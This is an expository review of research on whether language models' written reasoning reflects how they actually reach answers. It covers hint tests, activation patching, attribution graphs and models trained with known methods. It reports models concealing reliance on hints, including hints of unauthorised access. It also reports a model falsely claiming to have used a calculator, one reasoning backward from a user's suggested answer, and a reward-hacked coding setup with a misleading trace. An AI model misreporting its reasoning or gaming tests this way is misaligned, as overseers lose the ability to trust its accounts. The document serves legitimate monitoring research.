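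Deleting the base rate from the prompt would remove the contradiction, but the test would no longer measure how much the model relies on the trace when the prompt also gives a base rate.

The contradiction is much less of a problem if the trace never mentions what changed in the prompt. Some prompts contain information that changes a model's answer but does not appear in its trace. A tester can move such a trace to a prompt without that information, and no sentence in the trace will look out of place.

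### Testing for a source the model does not name

In a *hint test*, the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a suggested answer that differs from the model's first choice. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the tester checks whether its written reasoning gives the suggestion as a reason. The test therefore checks the method the model names against one specific alternative, which is taking the answer from the prompt. For example, the written reasoning may describe eliminating the other options when the model instead used the suggestion.

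Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 read worked examples where the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the position and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

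In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to the prompts of two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were statements that a Stanford professor favoured an option, and others were false metadata that included an answer. In another kind, the prompt stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it. Anthropic reports that when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group that included the unauthorised access hints, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions.

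Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to take the hinted answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they acknowledged using the hint in their traces less than 2% of the time. The work is limited because the questions didn't require a written trace. Anthropic notes that a model working on a harder problem may have to mention what it relied on.

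The rates also depend on the wording of the hint and on who judges the traces. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open models and found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the judge probably used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

Young judged the same traces in two ways. For hints that cited a professor, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, while a procedure that began by searching for phrases such as "professor said" classified 97.3% that way. Much of the gap is probably because mentioning a hint is different from relying on it. A trace that reads "the professor says C, but let me check" mentions the professor but doesn't show whether the opinion affected the answer. The stricter standard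 is the useful one for checking whether a model used the method it names.

A tester who reads only a model's final answer, and not its reasoning trace, would miss most of its admissions about the hint. In a rough keyword count, Young's study found hint-related words in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

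A model may switch to the suggested answer even without the hint. Suppose it switches on 30 out of 100 questions when given the hint, but would have switched on 5 of those 30 if the tester had just asked again without it. The hint then did not cause a sixth of the switches, and the traces for those switches are accurate without mentioning it. This matters most when the hint is correct, because the tester can only use questions that the model first got wrong, and the model may get some of them right on a second attempt. The tester can estimate how often the model would switch anyway by asking each question several times without the hint.

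The test also requires a model that follows hints. Newer Claude models follow incorrect hints less often than the models Chen and colleagues tested, but they still follow some, so hint tests can work on them. Correct hints affect the models' answers more, but a capable model gets few questions wrong without them, so the tester needs harder questions. Models also seem to acknowledge the two kinds of hint at different rates. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that used only misleading hints could therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges hints. Many newer models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so when the summary doesn't mention the hint, a tester can't tell whether the full trace did.

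### Is a trace that omits the hint unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues take such results as evidence that a trace should not count as an explanation without further checks. They require the trace's steps to be sound, the conclusion to depend on those steps, and the steps to state all the relevant causes. A trace that omits the influence of a hint fails the third requirement, even if every step in it is correct.

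They also found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers. Their conclusion is more moderate than their title. They recommend that people keep using traces to communicate with models but verify them with causal tests before relying on them. They accept that a trace can be informative even if it doesn't match the internal computation one-to-one.

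Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network combines many influences at once, and a short text has to leave some out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three sets of questions. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace did not acknowledge the hint.

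They then replaced each of these traces with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The results varied widely. With the professor hint, the answer changed in 61 of 158 cases for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of science questions, but in none of 83 cases for Gemma 3 4B on a set of yes-or-no questions. So the models had used the trace in some, but far from all, of the cases that a hint test would classify as unfaithful.

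Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. They sampled many traces for each question and calculated how often at least one of *k* traces acknowledged the hint. With 16 traces and the professor hint, this rate reached almost 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. The rate barely rose when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

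This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention can only stay the same or rise as *k* grows. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A model could therefore score almost 90% on this measure and still leave out the hint 87% of the time. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor's opinion. But a doctor normally reads only one trace, so the 13% chance that it mentions the hint is what matters to her.

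Their mediation analysis makes a stronger case. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* presents the results of Turpin and colleagues as evidence against a simple chain from question to trace to answer. Its argument is that the biasing feature changes the answer while the trace stays roughly constant, because no trace mentions the feature. But a trace with an argument for C differs from one with an argument for B, even if neither mentions the feature, so the feature may have changed the answer by changing the argument.

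To test this, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that a model had written with the hint in its prompt but that did not acknowledge the hint, and paired them with the prompt without the hint. They compared the probability of the hinted answer in this setup with its probability when the trace had also been written without the hint. The indirect effect was the difference, p(old, new) − p(old, old) in the notation above.

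With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two of the sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. Metadata that stated the answer mostly acted directly, while the black squares acted more through the trace. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, traces written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was removed, so any shift towards that answer must have come directly from the hint.

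These results have two weaknesses. The language model that judged the traces found only 31% of those that human readers thought had credited the hint, so some of the hints counted as unacknowledged were probably acknowledged. Two of the researchers' other tests gave nearly the same results when repeated on traces that contained no words from the hint. Some traces also include an answer before they end, and a model that merely copied that answer would show an indirect effect even if it ignored all the reasoning before it.

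Macar and colleagues address the copying problem by moving a trace to another prompt one sentence at a time. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 exam questions with a hint, a professor's incorrect suggestion, and found 40 questions where the hint made the model give the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose one trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence, placed each opening after the prompt without the hint, and had the model complete it 100 times.

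The suggested answer usually became gradually more common as the transplanted part grew, with no single sentence responsible. If the model had only copied a stated answer, the rise should have come suddenly, at the sentence stating it. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall.

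However, they chose only traces that ended at the suggested answer. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without any hint would probably also make the model more likely to give that answer. A useful control would be to transplant such traces too and see whether they have the same gradual effect.

These experiments show that a trace can help produce an answer even if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Such traces are therefore not always written to justify an answer already chosen. They are still incomplete, because a reader can't learn from them that a professor's opinion affected the result. Both sides recommend causal tests, so they disagree mainly about whether an omission should count as unfaithfulness. The evaluation organisation METR instead examined whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments, reported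 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggest that they might.

A hint can change a model's answer through the written reasoning or without it, and the difference matters when checking whether the model used the method it names. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours C, and the model's trace rules out A, B and D and then chooses C. The professor's opinion may have made the model too quick to reject the other options, and those rejections may then have led it to C. In that case the model did rely on elimination, but the hint biased its judgement of each option. Alternatively, the model may have chosen C because of the professor's opinion and written eliminations that had no effect on the answer.

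The tester can remove the hint from the prompt, then add the model's trace without its final choice. If the model returns to its original answer, the eliminations were not enough to produce C, and its claim to have used elimination is probably false. If it still chooses C, the eliminations can produce the answer without the professor's help. The tester should then ask about A, B and D in separate conversations, again without the hint. If the model no longer rules them out, it probably did so in the trace because of the professor's opinion.

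## Looking for the method inside the model

A model may rule out three diagnoses one by one in its trace, and editing the trace may show that the answer depends on those steps. These edits don't show what the network computed while writing the steps. When a model answers without a trace, there is no text to edit, and a claim such as "I ruled out the alternatives" can be true only of the internal computation. In both cases, the tester has to look for the method's parts among the numbers the network computes.

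### From reading a quantity to swapping it

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which later layers can use when processing that token and the ones after it. If the model internally uses one of the method's intermediate results, such as the prior odds or a verdict on one option, some of these numbers should encode it.

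To find them, a tester can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave three models strings of nested brackets and asked for the next closing bracket. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe predicted the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, yet the model got none of the answers right. That number doesn't determine which kind of bracket to close next. Gemma may also have failed at the form of the answer, since guessing among a few kinds would beat 0%. Still, a tester who had only the probe might have credited the model with a method that wasn't producing its answers.

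*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the quantity. The tester runs the model on two prompts, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning method predicts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If it goes through the state, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to Sacramento, even though the prompt still says Dallas. The answer should stay the same if the model relies on the direct link.

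Lindsey and colleagues ran this test with features instead of raw activations. They identified the California features on a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it name something other than a capital. The model was therefore using the two-step method, but they also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so it was using the shortcut too.

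A tester who copies raw activations from the Oakland prompt might accidentally copy the finished answer, Sacramento, instead of the state, and the result would look the same. It is safer for the second prompt to ask for the *largest city* in the state containing Oakland. The answer to that is Los Angeles, so if the patched run gives Sacramento, the tester has very probably copied the state and the model has then looked up its capital.

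The same design works for the disease example. Suppose the first prompt gives a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 10, and the second gives a base rate of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 2. Bayes' rule predicts a different answer for each value the tester might copy from the second run into the first.

| Copied from the second run | Posterior odds in the first run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
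| Nothing | 1/99 × 10 | 9% |
| The prior odds | 1/9 × 10 | 53% |
| The likelihood ratio | 1/99 × 2 | 2% |
| The finished answer | 1/9 × 2 | 18% |

Neither prompt on its own leads to an answer of 53% or 2%. If the tester can produce both answers by swapping different activations, that is strong evidence that the model represents the two quantities separately and combines them as Bayes' rule requires.

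Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*. The tester makes the same swap in the causal model and in the network, and compares the results over many pairs of prompts:

interchange-intervention accuracy = share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts

If the accuracy is high for every intermediate quantity, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description whose parts respond to interventions in the same way as the network's matching parts.

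### Patching a written step

The same technique can test whether a model uses what it has written. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models lists of made-up facts of the form "The r of X is Y". To find the rival of Grunkum's teacher, for example, a model had to look up the teacher and then the teacher's rival. The 250 problems took two to six look-ups, with 50 problems of each length. The models had to write down the result of every step before answering.

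For each step, the researchers wrote a second version of the problem, changing one fact so that the step led to a different name. The original list already contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so they could work out the new correct answer in advance. A program confirmed the answers for all 1,000 steps.

They ran the model on the altered problem and saved the activations at the tokens where it wrote the different name. They then reran the original problem to the end of the same step, inserted the saved activations at one layer, and let the model continue with the original name still in the text. They counted the answer as depending on the step only if the model reached the predicted answer, since a change to any other answer might only mean that the inserted activations had disrupted the computation.

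They used only problems that the model had originally solved in the right format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. These are the results for the larger model:

| Change | How often the answer became the target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the written step, at layer 8 | 76.9% | Main test |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% | Whether any patch would do |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% | How well patching can work |
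| Patch after the answer | 0% | Whether the procedure is sound |
| Patch in a name from an unrelated problem | 1–15% | Whether the model just repeats the patched name |
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2% | Comparison with a text intervention |

Patching the written step worked about 93% as often as patching the fact in the prompt (76.9 ÷ 83), so for this task, most of the written steps affected this model's answer.

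The last row comes from a text edit on the same problems and steps. In a case-by-case comparison, the text edit succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap was 20.2 points on problems with two look-ups and 6.6 points on those with six.

The smaller model relied less on its steps, with patching succeeding in 54.8% of cases and text editing in 67.6%. Its patching rate also fell from 68.4% with two look-ups to 29.7% with six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. This comparison covers two models from one family, which is too few to establish a trend with size.

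Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, and that testers should treat the results as upper bounds. But patching may understate this reliance. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where it can still affect later tokens. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the name. Even patching the fact in the prompt failed 17% of the time. Treating the two rates as a rough range is therefore safer than assuming the patching rate is correct.

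The result also depends on which layer is patched. In Qwen3-4B, the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because earlier layers had already passed the name to later tokens. A tester who patched only layer 25 would have wrongly concluded that the written steps had no effect.

### Whether later steps matter less

Ye and colleagues studied how the influence of a step depends on its position. They corrupted one step, cut off the rest of the trace and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure starts from the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable:

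loss of confidence = 100 × (margin with the original trace − margin with the corrupted trace) ÷ |margin with the original trace|

A score of 50 means that the corruption halved the lead, and a negative score means that the lead grew. On school mathematics problems, the average was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 61 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, the logic benchmark, it was 84 for DeepSeek, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these problems right, so it apparently reached the answers without the written steps, which may even have hindered it.

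The paper reports that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then decays. But on the logic problems, influence peaked at the last of the 16 steps for Llama and DeepSeek, so there was no later decay to observe. Ye and colleagues also note that a low score for a late step is ambiguous, because the correct steps before it may already have been enough to reach the answer. Their evidence for decay comes from editing text, so it doesn't show what changes inside the network as a trace goes on.

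### Tracing a computation without a guess

Before patching a quantity, a tester has to guess that the model uses it. Attribution graphs can suggest what to look for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build one. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network to imitate part of each layer using features that are easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

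For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others:

contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

The input to a feature is the sum of these contributions. The researchers hold the model's attention fixed to make this sum possible, and they add "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce. A full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the parts with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group related features by hand and test the resulting account by suppressing or activating those groups in the original model.

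Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to compare three reasoning traces by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model worked out the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it had used the steps it wrote.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers concluded that the model was guessing. But they couldn't rule out a computation that their method had missed. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because the cosines of random numbers tend to be close to 1 or −1.

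In the remaining case, the model needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, so those features helped produce that number.

The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer, which gave independent support for the graphs. On the cosine problem, the model's working changed so that it always reached the suggested answer. On the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always computed 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer.

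The graphs did not explain why the model used the suggestion. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find, and they caution that the cases don't show how well the method would work for an auditor without one.

### A diagnosis and its rival

One of their medical cases comes close to a claim of elimination. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances. It explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that visual disturbances would be a warning sign of a severe form.

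In the graph, the patient's details activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. They also activated features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual problems. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question became whether the patient had a reduced appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

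This is good evidence that the model represented both diagnoses and that the leading one determined its question, but it does not show that the model reached preeclampsia by eliminating the alternative. The model might have scored each diagnosis by how well it matched the symptoms and used the highest-scoring one. Removing that diagnosis would then make the model use the second-highest, as happened here.

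To test whether the model used elimination, the tester would need to find an internal representation that gallbladder disease has been ruled out. Suppressing that representation should make the model less sure of preeclampsia, because elimination would no longer leave only one diagnosis. If the model only scores the diagnoses by how closely each one resembles the case, there should be no such representation to suppress.

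In another case, the model's explanation suggested more comparison than the graph supports. A man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. It explained that the answer would significantly change the diagnostic approach. Chest pain does help to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. But the features for the blockage received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions.

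### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs are particularly poor at showing elimination because, by default, they include only active features. If a model rules out an option by suppressing the features that represent it, those features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem with features that represent being unable to answer a question, which the model suppresses when it recognises a name. They found these features by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. A tester could similarly compare a case in which the evidence excludes a diagnosis with one in which it doesn't.

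The graphs also take the attention pattern as given, so they can't explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had picked out that option, so it can't show whether the model eliminated 1776 and 1865 or simply recognised 1945. The researchers then found three features that seemed to mark the correct answer, and interventions confirmed that these features were important. They could only conjecture about the rest of the mechanism.

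Error nodes can also hide a computation. When a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

They address these problems mainly by testing each proposed mechanism in the original model. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing one feature had on the other. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later. A successful intervention can therefore support a mechanism that a graph suggests, but a mechanism missing from the graph may still exist. Finding no sign of elimination in a graph is only weak evidence that the model didn't eliminate anything.

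### Many partial methods at once

Sometimes a tester can't find a single method because the model combines many partial ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the result falls within a certain range, another when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number, and another when the two numbers in the problem are equal. No one heuristic is enough to give the answer, but together they make the right number the most likely output.

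Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where almost no feature represented the complete answer to a sum until the last few layers. (The separate estimate and last digit in 36+59 are examples of such partial results.)

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when the wording of a problem changes. They gave three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. In each format, they identified the neurons that most affected the answer, then selected those common to all three formats.

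In the later layers of the largest model, the researchers replaced the activations of all but about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer with average values, and the model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. When they replaced only the shared neurons' activations, performance fell sharply.

They then looked at calculations the model got right in one format but wrong as an equation. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, using about 50 neurons per layer. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

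Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that most failures come from the state of that circuit. The first experiments support a shared circuit. The repairs are weaker evidence about method, because the successful run used the same two numbers and its late activations probably already contained the correct answer. The tester may then have copied a finished answer into the failed run, as in the last row of the table for the disease example. That would correct the run whatever method it had been using.

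The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. In the largest model, on average only 30.6% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, although the types usually overlapped.

These findings matter when a model claims to have used a single procedure. If it says that it added in columns but wrote out no steps, a tester may look inside it for a carried 1 and find nothing. The list of rival methods should therefore include a collection of partial rules, which might produce errors that no single procedure would explain.

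### Whether a search can find any method in any network

To swap a quantity, the tester needs an *alignment map*, which specifies the activations that correspond to that quantity. The tester often trains the map to make the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. If the map is flexible enough, it might succeed regardless of what the network does.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to a network that solves it, if there is no limit on the map's complexity. The other main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some set of activations that would produce it. Roughly, the map can identify the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and insert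 activations that produce that answer, so the map does the computation that the tester attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be trained in practice. In one task, two people find something, one gives it to the other, and a model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the researchers reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random settings. Those models couldn't do the task, so they can't have contained a working method for it.

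One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not transform them in more complicated ways. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But the linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear map intuitively more convincing but can't justify this formally.

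It is also unclear whether language models store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can mislead too, by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

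A better safeguard is to test the map on examples it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised details of the training examples. The tester should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search finds the method there too, finding it in the trained model is very weak evidence that the model uses it.

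The theorem isn't a problem for every kind of patching. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane didn't train a map. They copied all the activations at the tokens of a written step, and their main choice was which layer to patch. Lindsey and colleagues used trained features, but trained them to reproduce the model's activity in general, not to make a particular method fit.

### When several accounts fit

Even without an overly flexible map, more than one account can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

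The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, with at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

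Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, so the problem may be less severe for them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

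The paper discusses two main responses. Researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. Or they could add stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In the paper's experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation.

To check a claim about method, the tester needs to run the same search for each rival method. If elimination and recognition both fit a model's activations perfectly, the test hasn't distinguished between them. The tester then needs swaps for which the two methods predict different answers, just as a diagnostic item uses changes to the problem for which their predictions differ. XOR allows few such swaps because it has only four combinations of inputs, but a medical question with many possible findings allows many more.

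### Who can run these tests

All the internal tests require access to a model's activations. Anyone with suitable hardware and expertise can get that access for an open-weight model, whose internal settings are public. This is how university researchers could patch Qwen and Llama models. For a closed model such as Claude, usually only the developer and people it gives access to can run these tests.

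Attribution graphs also require someone to train the replacement features, which Ameisen and colleagues say takes significant resources up front. They published guidance and the code for their viewing interface to help others replicate the work. Lindsey and colleagues say that once the features exist, an experienced person can usually understand a graph's overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer.

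A doctor who uses a closed model can't run any of these tests, but she can repeat the part of the cosine study that didn't require access to the model's internals. She can suggest a different answer in a new conversation and check whether the model's written reasoning changes to support it.

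## Testing the tests on models whose method is known

If a test finds that a model did not use elimination as it claimed, either the claim is false or the test is wrong, and repeating the test on the same model won't settle which. Testers can instead check the test on a *known-method model*, which someone has trained or built so that the tester knows which method it uses. People check thermometers in melting ice for the same reason: they already know its temperature.

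Human judgement is a poor substitute for testing on models whose method is known. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) scores eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces against labels from human annotators, who can spot a contradiction in a trace but can't see the computation behind it. Labels can also mislead because of errors in their documentation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that the documentation of one such benchmark swapped the codes for faithful and unfaithful traces, so anyone who relied on it would have scored a good detector as a bad one.

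### Making a model with a known method

Testers can train a small network on an artificial task and control what it learns. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two methods for a network that reads one item, then writes a second and a third. In stepwise reasoning, the third item depends only on the second, while in skip-step reasoning it depends only on the first. Both methods produce the same text when the second item is correct. If the tester replaces the second item with a wrong one, the third item changes accordingly in a stepwise network but stays the same in a skip-step network. A check that can't distinguish these two networks is unlikely to work on a large model.

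A tester can also restrict the task so that only one method works, as Todd and colleagues did by removing every fact their network could have copied. A correct answer then shows only that the network can use that method, and it doesn't show even this if the tester has overlooked another method that works.

Testers come closest to the failure they worry about when they give a model a different method but leave its description of the method unchanged. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a model has to repair faulty code and earns a reward if the code passes certain visible tests. The model can cheat by writing a table of the expected output for each test, while its trace describes a search for the bug. A simple program can find such a table in the code, so the tester knows how the model passed without trusting the trace.

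Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different reasons for the same answer. They gave one copy the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Both copies should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first. A good test of faithfulness should therefore score the Berlin explanation above the London one on the first copy. A random score would do so half the time.

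They tried seven such tests on two models and four tasks, and none beat chance in all eight comparisons. Adding mistakes to the trace picked the faithful explanation between 40% and 60% of the time. On fact-checking questions, replacing the trace with dots picked it 82% of the time with Qwen 2.5 7B but only 28% with Gemma 2 9B. Paraphrasing did best, beating chance in five of the eight comparisons.

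Some of these failures may come from the planted facts rather than the tests. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one, and on one task it did so less than half the time. The scoring also puts tests with a yes-or-no result at a disadvantage, because a tie counts as a failure. On fact-checking, cutting the trace short scored 3% as a yes-or-no test and 75% when they measured the change in probability.

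None of these approaches establishes whether a planted method behaves like one that a model learns in ordinary training. Brief extra training may put the new method in an unusual part of the network, or leave the old method in place beside it. A check could then detect every planted method but miss those learned in ordinary training.

### Asking models for weights they have learned

Known-method models can also show whether a model's own account of its method is any good. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth preferred the condo with the higher score:

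score = sum over the five attributes of (weight × value of the attribute)

The models saw 50 choices for each character but never saw the weights. To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues gave them 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights that best explained their answers. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

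In separate conversations, the researchers then asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They compared the replies with the learned weights, since an accurate report should describe what the model does and not what its trainers intended. The correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in its weights. The reports are informative, but a reader couldn't rely on the reported weight of any one attribute.

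Informed guessing explains very little of this result. Most people like high ceilings, so a model could report a high weight for ceilings without any information about itself. Random weights largely prevent this, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. But fine-tuning was imperfect, so the model's original common sense may still have influenced its choices, and a common-sense guess could then partly match them. The researchers therefore put the same questions to the original models, which had the common sense but not the training. The original models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made a choice and reported a weight in the same conversation.

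Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people, about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had never learned from examples, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is harder to interpret because, without such examples, a model relies on common sense to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, and common sense could also produce an accurate report.

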